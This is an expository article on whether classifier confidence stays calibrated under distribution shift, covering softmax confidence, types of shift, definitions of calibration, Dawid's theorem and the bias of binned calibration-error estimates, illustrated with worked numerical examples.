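# Calibration as a Test of Predictive Uncertainty Under Distribution Shift

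## Confidence, accuracy and shifted data

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster reports and how often the forecast events happen. If a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the service is calibrated at that level. Machine-learning researchers apply the same test to classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories and assign a probability to each category.

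A classifier's probabilities matter most when its inputs stop resembling its training data, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or snow covers a road that the training photographs showed in sunshine. One common check in such cases is whether the classifier becomes less certain. Calibration is a stricter requirement, because the certainty that remains must match how often the classifier is right.

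### From an image to a confidence

A small classifier might have to label a photograph of a cat as cat, dog or fox. A neural network turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer combines the features into one raw score, or logit, for each answer. In ViT-B/16, an image network that *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses as a running example, 768 features feed 1,000 logits, one for each category in the ImageNet photo collection. For the cat photograph, the small classifier's logits might be 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox.

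A logit can take any value, negative ones included, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function gives it the form of one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of answer $k$ and $K$ is the number of answers. Exponentiation makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. In the example the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. That list is the predictive distribution. The classifier answers with the most probable category, and its confidence is the probability of that answer, 0.844. (Shin and Kim call this number the maximum softmax probability, a name that turns up often in the literature.)

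Confidence uses only the top entry of the list. Predictive entropy uses all of it:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the cat photograph has an entropy of 0.52, against a maximum of 1.10 for three answers. If blurring the photograph changes the logits to 1.5, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122, so confidence drops to about 55% and entropy rises to 0.95. Entropy usually rises as confidence falls, but two distributions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a confidence of 60%, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

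The softmax formula guarantees only positive numbers that sum to one, so a confidence of 0.844 may not match how often the classifier is right. Each prediction has its own confidence but is simply right or wrong, so accuracy, the share of correct answers, has to be measured over a group. Checking the 0.844 means collecting many photographs that the classifier labels with that confidence and counting how many labels are correct. Perfect calibration means, roughly, that accuracy equals confidence at every confidence level.

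Softmax also divides all the probability among the $K$ listed answers and leaves nothing for "none of these", so confidence is never below $1/K$. A classifier of the ten digits is at least 10% confident in some digit, whatever image it receives.

### Three ways for the data to change

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the data by a joint distribution over inputs $X$ and correct labels $Y$, which splits into two factors:

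$$\pi(X, Y) = \pi(X)\,\pi(Y \mid X)$$

The factor $\pi(X)$ is how often each input occurs, and $\pi(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that each answer is correct for a given input. That probability need not be zero or one, since a hastily written digit may be a 1 or a 7. The source distribution is the joint distribution behind the training data and the validation data, the labelled examples that developers hold back to check and adjust the model. Most models rely on the assumption that test data come from this same distribution, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the test data and the source distribution.

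**Covariate shift** changes $\pi(X)$ but leaves $\pi(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. The term goes back to Shimodaira in 2000, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). A textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), illustrates it with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) uses a driving system trained in sunny weather that then encounters snow, which doesn't change what counts as a car. A model that had learned $\pi(Y \mid X)$ exactly for every input would still be exact under covariate shift, but real models learn it well only where the training data were plentiful.

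**A changed relation between input and answer**, which researchers usually call concept shift, means that the same input now calls for a different answer, or for the same answers with different probabilities. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden turn in the economy or a new loan policy. After such a change, an applicant with the same income and debts as last year's applicant has a different chance of defaulting, and nothing in the application form shows it. At the extreme, as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out, swapping the probabilities of the two answers in a yes-or-no task would leave the inputs unchanged but make the old and new tasks contradict each other. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that no quantification method, or learning system in general, can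 be robust to arbitrary changes of this sort.

A change in how common each answer is usually belongs here too, although the taxonomy that *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) reproduces puts it in a separate category, called prior probability shift or label shift. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray appears ten times as often in sick patients as in healthy ones. Where half the patients are sick, a patient with the shadow has a 91% probability of being sick. In a screening programme where one person in twenty is sick, that probability falls to 34%, so $\pi(Y \mid X)$ has changed a lot even though sick patients look the same as before.

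**Unknown-class inputs** have a correct label that is not among the answers the model can give. In the driving example, this is a deer, which the system has no category for. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Every available answer is wrong, but softmax still divides all the probability among them, and it may concentrate on one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cat-dog classifier that may confidently misclassify an airplane if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

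The terminology is inconsistent. "Out of distribution" can mean any of the three cases. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, apply it to inputs from any joint distribution other than the source, which covers everything above, while much of the work on detecting such inputs considers only new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) criticizes the detection benchmarks for not specifying which type of shift they are meant to capture. "Label shift" is also ambiguous. Statistical papers use it for a change in class frequencies, while Yang and colleagues use it for the arrival of new classes.

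The term "covariate shift" causes the most confusion in work on corrupted images, which are photographs with added noise, blur or artificial fog. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023), Li and colleagues, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) all classify these images as covariate shift. Li and colleagues describe covariate shifts as "label preserving". *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) states the strict definition, in which $\pi(Y \mid X)$ is the same before and after the shift, and then treats ImageNet-C as covariate shift by design. ImageNet-C consists of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs under 15 test corruptions at five strengths, plus four further corruptions for tuning. Each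 corrupted picture keeps the label of its clean original, so the correct label is still one of the thousand valid ones, but this does not ensure that a given array of pixels has the same label probabilities as before.

Rotating handwritten digits, one of the shifts Ovadia and colleagues use, can change $\pi(Y \mid X)$ without changing the set of valid labels. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees keeps its label, but among upright digits an image with the same pixels would almost certainly be a 9. Under heavy blur, it is hard to check whether $\pi(Y \mid X)$ has changed, because the source data contain hardly any similar images.

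Even the weaker claim, that the original label stays correct, is an assumption about the task. The satellite-image study *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds synthetic cloud to images when testing classification but not when testing segmentation, where the model labels an image region by region. In one of the segmentation datasets the task is to find cloud, so adding more would change the correct answer. The loose usage does little harm for most purposes, but it matters when someone takes a theorem that needs the strict condition and applies it to blurred photographs.

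### What to ask of uncertainty on unfamiliar data

One test of a model's uncertainty is whether it rises when the data shift. Another is whether it is calibrated on both the old and the new data, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct in each.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) evaluated calibration separately from uncertainty on unfamiliar data. They treated calibration as agreement between forecasts and long-run frequencies. They also tested whether a network "knows what it knows", meaning that a network trained on one dataset should output high uncertainty on a completely different one. To do this, they measured the entropy of predictions on unknown classes, for instance by giving letters to a network trained on digits. Entropy was a reasonable choice for such inputs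 because they had no true probabilities to compare the predictions with and could only expect predictions closer to uniform.

For shifted inputs that still belong to one of the model's known classes, Ovadia and colleagues wanted both higher uncertainty and calibration. They wrote that predictive entropy should rise as accuracy falls, and that a model calibrated on the training and validation distributions should ideally stay calibrated on shifted data. For inputs from unknown classes, they kept the older criterion of high entropy and reported only diagnostics that don't need correct labels. A model can't be fully calibrated on these inputs, because its accuracy is zero and its confidence is always above zero.

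The expectation that uncertainty should rise under shift assumes, as Ovadia and colleagues state, that the shift makes the model less accurate. If a hospital's new scanner produces sharper images and the classifier makes fewer mistakes on them, a calibrated model should become more confident, even though the data have shifted. High entropy also does not show that an input comes from outside the source distribution. Li and colleagues separate uncertainty about which known label is correct from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the source distribution at all. An ordinary but ambiguous image can have high entropy because its label is unclear, even though it clearly belongs to the source distribution.

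Even if a model becomes less certain when it should, a user still needs its confidence values to be right. Guo and colleagues mention automated health care, in which control should pass to human doctors when a diagnosis network has low confidence. Suppose a hospital uses a fixed rule that sends every case below 90% confidence to a doctor and lets the rest go through automatically. The following figures are invented for illustration.

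| Per 1,000 scans | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to a doctor | 300 | 600 |
| Cases accepted automatically | 700 | 400 |
| Average confidence of accepted cases | 95% | 94% |
| Accuracy of accepted cases | 95% | 80% |
| Errors that confidence would lead one to expect | 35 | 24 |
| Errors that go through | 35 | 80 |

With the new scanner, the model is much less confident, and twice as many cases reach a doctor. Someone who checked only the direction of this change would miss that the number of undetected errors has more than doubled, even though the confidences of the accepted cases suggest that it has fallen. If the model had stayed calibrated on the new scans, its accuracy on the accepted cases would have matched their average confidence, which the rule keeps at 90% or above. Underconfidence is also a problem, because a model that reports 85% confidence on cases it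 gets right 97% of the time sends all of them to doctors, who find very little to correct.

A fair objection to this example is that a threshold rule needs only a score that ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and the score need not be a probability. Jaeger and colleagues write the rule in that general form, accepting a prediction when its score $g(x)$ is at least $\tau$ and filtering it out otherwise. Halving both $\tau$ and every score would leave the accepted cases unchanged. They criticise research on predictive uncertainty for conflating failure detection with calibration, and propose to judge failure detection by error rates across all thresholds. For Shin and Kim, too, the safety of a system that accepts its own confident predictions depends on this ranking.

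They are right wherever the user can choose a new threshold, but that requires labelled cases from the new distribution. A hospital with several hundred confirmed diagnoses from a new scanner might find that a 97% cut-off now gives the error rate it wants. It could then keep using the model safely despite its poor calibration. On the day the scanner arrives, the hospital has no such diagnoses, and the old rule protects patients only if predictions made with 90% confidence are still right about 90% of the time.

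## What perfect calibration requires

The hospital's threshold rule depends only on predictions with a confidence of 90% or more. Perfect calibration extends the same requirement to every confidence level. Guo and colleagues define it as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ is the correct label and $\hat{P}$ is the model's confidence.

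### Reading the definition

The vertical bar means "given that", so for a confidence of 0.8 the left-hand side is the model's accuracy on all the predictions it makes with that confidence, regardless of how else the inputs differ. Suppose the model makes 100 such predictions. Sixty are for easy photographs, which it always labels correctly, and 40 are for hard ones, half of which it labels correctly. That makes 60 + 20 = 80 correct answers, so the model is calibrated at 0.8, even though no photograph in the group has an 80% chance of a correct label.

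Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, treats it as an advantage that calibration does not assess individual forecasts. In weather forecasting, his subject, it is hard even to say what the "true" probability of rain on a particular day would be, but anyone can calculate the share of days with a 30% forecast on which it rained.

The equation must hold for every $p$, and comparing averages cannot establish that. Suppose a model makes 200 predictions, half of them with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6:

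| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Average: 0.75 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0 |

The average confidence equals the overall accuracy, yet the model is overconfident by ten percentage points at one confidence level and underconfident by ten at the other. A user who accepts only the predictions made with 90% confidence expects 10 errors in 100 predictions and gets 20. A difference between average confidence and overall accuracy still proves that the model is miscalibrated, because the two must be equal if accuracy equals confidence at every level.

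"Every $p$" covers only the confidence levels that the model uses. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) includes this restriction in its definition. If nobody forecasts a 37% chance of rain, there is no frequency of rain on such days to compare with 37%. A classifier of the ten digits has no condition to meet at 5%, because its confidence cannot fall below 10%.

A neural network's confidence can take any value in a continuous range, so a network may report 0.8137 only once. Guo and colleagues point out that nobody can therefore compute the left-hand side of the equation from a finite sample. Practical measures such as the expected calibration error (ECE) instead group predictions with similar confidence. Guo and colleagues also state that perfect calibration is impossible in all practical settings, so it serves as a standard for measuring how far a model falls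 short.

The probability $\mathbb{P}$ in the equation is taken over the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels, $\pi(X, Y)$. If that distribution changes, different inputs may receive a confidence of 0.8, and the model may label a different share of them correctly, even though its weights stay the same. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore complete only if it names the distribution, as in "calibrated on scans from the old scanner." When Guo and colleagues compare methods for repairing calibration, they assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, so their results concern only the source distribution.

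### Stronger versions

The definition above covers only the answer the model gives and pools all inputs with the same confidence. Stronger definitions cover more of the predictive distribution or pool fewer inputs.

**Class-wise calibration** applies the requirement to the probability of each class separately. If $p_k(X)$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $k$, then

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid p_k(X) = q) = q \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q$$

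A model can meet the original definition but fail this one. Suppose the cat, dog and fox classifier assigns the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to each of 100 photographs and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) to each of another 100. It answers "cat" for the first hundred, of which 80 show cats, and "dog" for the second hundred, of which 40 show dogs. Its confidence is always 0.6 and it is right on 120 of the 200 photographs, so it meets the original definition. But its "dog" answers are wrong more often than right.

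Guo and colleagues use the class-by-class view to extend methods designed for yes-or-no questions. They treat each class as its own yes-or-no problem, fit a separate correction for each, and then rescale the corrected probabilities so that they add up to one. This rescaling can disturb the calibration from the separate corrections.

**Calibration of the whole predictive distribution** is stricter again. Among all inputs that receive the same list of probabilities $v = (v_1, \dots, v_K)$, each class must occur with its stated frequency:

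$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid p(X) = v) = v_k \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and every } v$$

With only two classes this adds nothing to the class-wise version, because one probability fixes the other. With three it does, as these invented counts show:

| Probabilities for cat, dog, fox | Photographs | Cats | Dogs | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
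| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

The classifier is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.6, and it also passes the class-wise test. For example, it gives 200 photographs a cat probability of 0.2, and 10 + 30 = 40 of them, or 20%, show cats. Its dog and fox probabilities pass the same check. Yet when the classifier answers "cat", it gives dog and fox equal probabilities, although dogs are three times as common as foxes among those photographs. An error like this doesn't affect someone who uses only the top answer, but it matters a great deal to a doctor who wants to know which disease to test for next if the first diagnosis is wrong.

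**Calibration within groups** requires accuracy to equal confidence separately in each group $g$ of inputs, such as the scans from each scanner or the patients of each age band:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p, G = g) = p$$

Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on 100 scans from each of two scanners and gets 90 right on one and 70 right on the other. It is calibrated on the pooled scans but miscalibrated on each scanner separately, and it stays calibrated on the pool only while both scanners contribute the same number of scans.

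Dawid gives an example of a forecasting error that no pooled check on confidence levels would reveal. A forecaster assumes that each day's weather is independent of the day before, when in fact rain tends to persist. After $n$ days, of which $r$ were rainy, the forecast for the next day is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, which approaches the long-run share of rainy days. Suppose, for example, that rain follows a rainy day 55% of the time and a dry day 15% of the time, which makes 25% of all days rainy. The forecasts settle at 25%, so the forecaster is calibrated. But on days that follow rain, the forecast is still 25%, while it rains 55% of the time.

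A user must be able to identify the groups before learning the correct answer. Otherwise someone could select only the wrong predictions, and every model would fail. Within that limit, the groups can become finer until each input is its own group. A model whose whole predictive distribution is calibrated on these groups predicts $\pi(Y \mid X)$ exactly for every input. The original definition requires much less. A model can satisfy it perfectly even if its predictions contain almost no information about individual inputs.

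### Calibration without discrimination

The simplest perfectly calibrated model ignores its inputs. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg call this forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the long-run frequency. Similarly, if 95% of the X-rays in a screening programme show healthy patients, a classifier that labels every X-ray "healthy" with 95% confidence is calibrated but never finds a sick patient.

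What these forecasters lack is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. DeGroot and Fienberg study a related property, refinement, which lets them compare forecasters who are all well calibrated. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could reproduce the second one's forecasts by randomly blurring the first one's. The forecaster who always states the base rate is the least refined, and one who announces only 0% or 100% and is always correct is the most refined. Roughly speaking, more refined forecasts lie closer to the two extremes. Some pairs of forecasters cannot be ranked in this way, because neither one's forecasts are a blurred version of the other's. (The Brier score, a squared-error score for probability forecasts, combines calibration and refinement in one number.)

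Averaging calibrated forecasts can also produce a miscalibrated one. DeGroot and Fienberg show this with the two extreme forecasters. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, the average of their forecasts is 65% before every rainy day and 15% before every dry one. It always rains after a 65% forecast and never after a 15% forecast, so the average is badly underconfident in both directions. Deep ensembles average the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks, so an ensemble may be miscalibrated even if all its members are calibrated.

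The opposite case is a model that discriminates perfectly and is poorly calibrated. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, imagine two programs that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Confidence when right | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.95 | 0.4 |
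| Accuracy at each confidence level | 95% at 0.95 | 100% at 0.6, 0% at 0.4 |
| Calibration | perfect | off by 0.4 at both levels |
| Discrimination | none | perfect |

An investor who acts on Model B only when its confidence is 0.6 never loses money on a wrong prediction. Model A offers many more investments, but each carries a 5% risk of error, and its output doesn't show which ones will fail. Galil and colleagues measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC captures Model B's advantage, but ECE and the Brier score do not.

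Galil and colleagues describe Model B as superior, but that depends on the cost of mistakes. On 1,000 stocks, Model A makes 950 correct predictions and 50 wrong ones, while Model B makes 400 usable predictions, all correct. If a wrong investment loses less than 11 times what a correct one earns, an investor does better by following all of Model A's predictions. Galil and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on the task, and note that some tasks don't allow a model to abstain and need well-calibrated probabilities instead.

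Model B is also easier to repair. An investor who has watched it for a while can read 0.6 as "right" and 0.4 as "wrong", which makes the score both calibrated and perfectly discriminating. Model A gives every prediction the same value, so no relabelling can separate its good predictions from its bad ones. Repairing Model B does require labelled cases, as does choosing a new threshold for the hospital.

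In real networks, calibration and discrimination often don't improve together, so someone choosing a model for one can't assume it will have the other. Galil and colleagues evaluated 484 ImageNet classifiers and found a correlation of −0.5 between AUROC and ECE, so models with better discrimination tended to have smaller calibration errors. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 networks in the ResNet family, but +0.76 among 28 in the XCiT family, where networks that were better at separating right from wrong answers tended to have larger calibration errors.

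### Dawid's theorem

The examples so far judge forecasters by comparing their forecasts with outcomes. In the early 1980s, statisticians also asked what forecasters should expect of their own calibration. This mattered to Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by the laws of probability as evidence arrives. Their standard of rationality is coherence. In statistician Bruno de Finetti's version, a person's probabilities are coherent if no set of bets at the corresponding odds would guarantee a loss.

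Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian must expect to be calibrated. He considers a forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day for the next day and knows everything that has happened so far. Let $Q$ be the forecaster's own probability distribution over all future observations, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains on day $i$ and 0 otherwise. The forecast for day $i$ is

$$q_i = Q(Y_i = 1 \mid \text{everything known on day } i-1)$$

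Someone then selects a set of test days. The selection can follow any rule, as long as it uses only information available on the day before each test day. Among the test days up to day $k$, let $f_k$ be the share on which it rained and $\bar{q}_k$ the average forecast. The theorem says that, with probability one according to $Q$,

$$f_k - \bar{q}_k \to 0$$

if the number of test days grows without limit.

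The proof works like the law of large numbers. Under $Q$, each forecast error $Y_i - q_i$ has expected value zero, whatever happened on earlier days, so the forecaster doesn't expect errors to build up in either direction. Each error has variance at most 1/4, so the average error over $n$ test days has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is half a percentage point for 10,000 days. Dawid completes the proof using martingales, which are models of fair games.

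If the test days are those with a forecast close to 30%, the theorem implies that the forecaster expects rain on about 30% of them, which is ordinary calibration. If the test days are those that follow rain, it implies that the forecaster expects to be calibrated on those days. A coherent forecaster therefore expects to be calibrated on every group of days that anyone could pick out in advance.

Dawid saw a problem in this result. Suppose the forecaster also announces a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80% of the temperatures turn out to be above it. An outside observer would say the forecasts should be raised. But the forecaster assigned each "above the median" event a probability of one half, given everything known at the time, and must therefore regard so many high temperatures as an extraordinary coincidence. Correcting future forecasts in response would mean departing from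 $Q$, which is incoherent. A coherent forecaster must thus give miscalibration a probability of zero, although miscalibrated forecasters are common and no realistic person is so sure of being an exception. This conflicts with Cromwell's rule, which in the form Dawid favours reserves zero probability for events that one can safely ignore.

### When the expectation is false

Dawid's theorem makes no assumption about the weather. The "probability one" in it is the forecaster's own probability, so a forecaster with a wrong model can be certain of being calibrated and still be mistaken. The forecaster who ignores the persistence of rain believes that the days are independent and is sure that rain will follow rain 25% of the time, but it does so 55% of the time. More data will not help, because the model assigns no probability to persistence.

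Dawid wondered whether some distribution might avoid the problem by adjusting to its own past errors while remaining coherent, which he thought doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that it is impossible. For any $Q$, he constructs weather for which $Q$ is miscalibrated. Whenever the forecast is $x$, it rains with probability $x + 1/2$ if $x$ is at most one half, and with probability $1 - x$ otherwise. For example, it rains 80% of the time when the forecast is 30%, and 10% of the time when it is 90%.

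Oakes's weather is contrived because it has to react to the forecasts, which ordinary weather does not do. His result rules out a universal guarantee of calibration but does not show that failure is common. Dawid also shows that the forecasts will become calibrated, as the forecaster expects, if the forecaster's model includes the true distribution among its possibilities and the data eventually identify it. For a classifier under distribution shift, it is difficult to know whether the model includes the true distribution of data it has not yet encountered.

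Joseph Kadane, defending the Bayesian position in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepts the theorem but does not find it alarming. He regards coherence as a very mild requirement that beliefs be consistent. For example, a person who is certain it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, though Kadane expects such a person to be proved wrong within days. He adds that nobody could write down a complete $Q$, because that would require anticipating every future observation and discovery. In his view, it is not unreasonable to believe that one will learn everything learnable in the infinitely distant future, and no finite run of bad forecasts can contradict a statement about a limit.

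These points make the theorem less embarrassing for Bayesians, but they don't help someone who must decide now whether to trust a forecaster and has only a finite record to judge by.

*The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequency as irrelevant to evaluating any single event's probability. It proposes defining good calibration for a person's entire body of opinion instead, and proves that every coherent opinion satisfies this definition. Under this definition, calibration cannot distinguish a coherent forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time from a coherent one whose 90% forecasts come true half the time.

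A similar dispute later arose over theorems that Bayesians are certain to converge to the truth. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that these theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality because they make a kind of arrogance mandatory. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that the conditions behind this criticism are self-defeating because they themselves require extreme prior opinions about the long-run behavior of observed frequencies. They propose judging modesty by whether people with rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can settle their disputes. Both positions concern what a rational person may believe, and neither would make a particular forecaster's probabilities match the facts.

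Dawid's own answer suits machine learning best. He notes that the dilemma would be harmless for a constructed statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program that its developers tune on one set of patients and apply to new ones. Nobody regards such a program as infallible, so its users can modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. Dawid recommends that people treat their own probabilities just as tentatively, even though this is incoherent by de Finetti's standard, and he admits that it does not guarantee better calibration. In *Coherence and calibration*, Draper (2006) likewise wants both criteria to guide Bayesian work. He argues that whether a vague prior distribution leads to good calibration depends on a judgement about how past observations relate to future ones.

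The theorem also requires feedback, which a deployed classifier often lacks. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent person who learns each outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, a coherent person who regards a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if that person also regards the events as independent.

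Suppose an engineer thinks a hospital's new scanner is equally likely to leave a classifier's accuracy at 95% or reduce it to 75%. The coherent probability that any one diagnosis is correct is then 85%. If the engineer assigns 85% to each of the next thousand diagnoses without learning any outcomes, the share of correct ones will be close to either 95% or 75%, and the engineer knows in advance that it will not be 85%. A few dozen confirmed diagnoses would probably show which case applies, and the engineer could then adjust later probabilities towards the right value.

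## How calibration is measured on shifted data

The engineer can estimate only the classifier's overall accuracy from a few dozen confirmed diagnoses. Measuring calibration takes many more, because it requires estimating accuracy at each confidence level.

### From labelled cases to one number

The measurement should start with a random sample of labelled cases from the new distribution. If doctors confirm only the diagnoses they doubted, the sample will probably contain too many errors. The sample should also exclude any cases used to adjust the model. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, split the ImageNet validation photographs into 20,000 for correcting a network's probabilities, 5,000 for choosing the confidence groups and 25,000 for measuring the remaining error.

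The next step is to group the predictions by confidence. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal intervals, or bins. Bin $B_m$ holds the predictions whose confidence is above $(m-1)/M$ and at most $m/M$. For each bin they compute the accuracy $a_m$ and the mean confidence $c_m$:

$$a_m = \frac{k_m}{n_m} \qquad c_m = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i \in B_m} \hat{p}_i$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in the bin, $k_m$ is how many of them are correct, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$. With $n$ predictions in all, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by bin size, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest difference in any bin:

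$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,|a_m - c_m| \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_m |a_m - c_m|$$

Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions from the source distribution and 1,000 from a shifted one. It uses only three confidence levels, and each has its own bin.

| Confidence | Source: correct / predictions | Source accuracy | Shifted: correct / predictions | Shifted accuracy | Shifted gap |
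|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 665 / 700 | 0.95 | 300 / 400 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| 0.75 | 150 / 200 | 0.75 | 210 / 350 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| 0.55 | 55 / 100 | 0.55 | 125 / 250 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| All | 870 / 1,000 | 0.87 | 635 / 1,000 | 0.635 | +0.145 |

On the source data every gap is zero, so the ECE is zero. On the shifted data it is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the maximum error is 0.20. The classifier became less certain on the shifted data, where its average entropy rose and its average confidence fell from 87% to 78%, but its accuracy fell much further.

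A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. The source points lie on the diagonal, while the shifted points fall further below it from left to right. The classifier is therefore most overconfident where its confidence is highest. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains. For this reason, forecasters traditionally draw a histogram of the confidences next to it.

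Predictions have to be grouped by confidence. The definition printed in Ovadia and colleagues instead groups them by the probability of the correct label. In a yes-or-no task, a wrong answer given with 95% confidence would fall in the 5% bin, and every bin would hold only correct answers or only wrong ones. The perfectly calibrated source predictions in the table would get an ECE of 0.191. The printed condition is probably a mistake, since the rest of the formula uses the model's answer, but code that follows it literally will produce meaningless numbers.

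### How the estimate goes wrong

All the gaps in the shifted example have the same sign, so even a single bin for all 1,000 predictions would give an ECE of 0.145. Gaps of opposite signs cancel when they share a bin. The model described earlier, overconfident by ten points at 0.9 and underconfident by ten at 0.6, would have an ECE of zero with only two bins, because both levels lie in the upper half. Kumar and colleagues prove that the binned error never exceeds the true error. They also show that for any choice of bins, there is an extreme case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In their ImageNet experiment, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02 for a recalibrated network, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

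That result concerns unlimited data. With a finite sample, chance pushes the estimate the other way. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.55, the number correct will typically differ from 55 by about four. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance deviations add up instead of canceling. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with the source confidences in the table, the expected ECE is about 0.013 with 1,000 predictions and about 0.04 with 100.

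This bias can make calibration appear to worsen under shift when it has not, because labelled shifted data are usually much scarcer than labelled source data. With 10,000 source cases and 100 shifted ones, measured ECE would rise roughly tenfold even if the classifier stayed perfectly calibrated.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) ran a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated model with the confidences of a real image network. The standard estimate of calibration error, with 15 equal-width bins, was systematically large even though the true error was zero. In another simulation, a test with fewer than 500 cases could detect miscalibration only if it exceeded ten percentage points, and detecting two points took more than 10,000 cases. With several hundred confirmed diagnoses, the hospital would probably notice an error as large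 as the one in the table, but it could easily miss a five-point error.

The choice of bins is therefore a trade-off, since wide bins allow more cancellation and narrow bins contain more noise. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different reliability diagrams. Rankings of methods can change too. Roelofs and colleagues compared three ways of correcting the probabilities from ten image classifiers. The correction with the lowest standard ECE also had the lowest true error, by their best estimate, for only three of the ten classifiers.

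Equal-width bins also fill very unevenly. Networks tend to be highly confident, so one or two bins usually determine most of the ECE (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019, *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*). A nearly empty bin, by contrast, can determine the maximum error. Suppose the shifted data contained five more predictions, all with a confidence of 0.65, and two were correct. Their gap of 0.25 would become the new maximum error, although a perfectly calibrated classifier would get two or fewer of five such predictions right about a quarter of the time. The five predictions would add only about 0.001 to the ECE.

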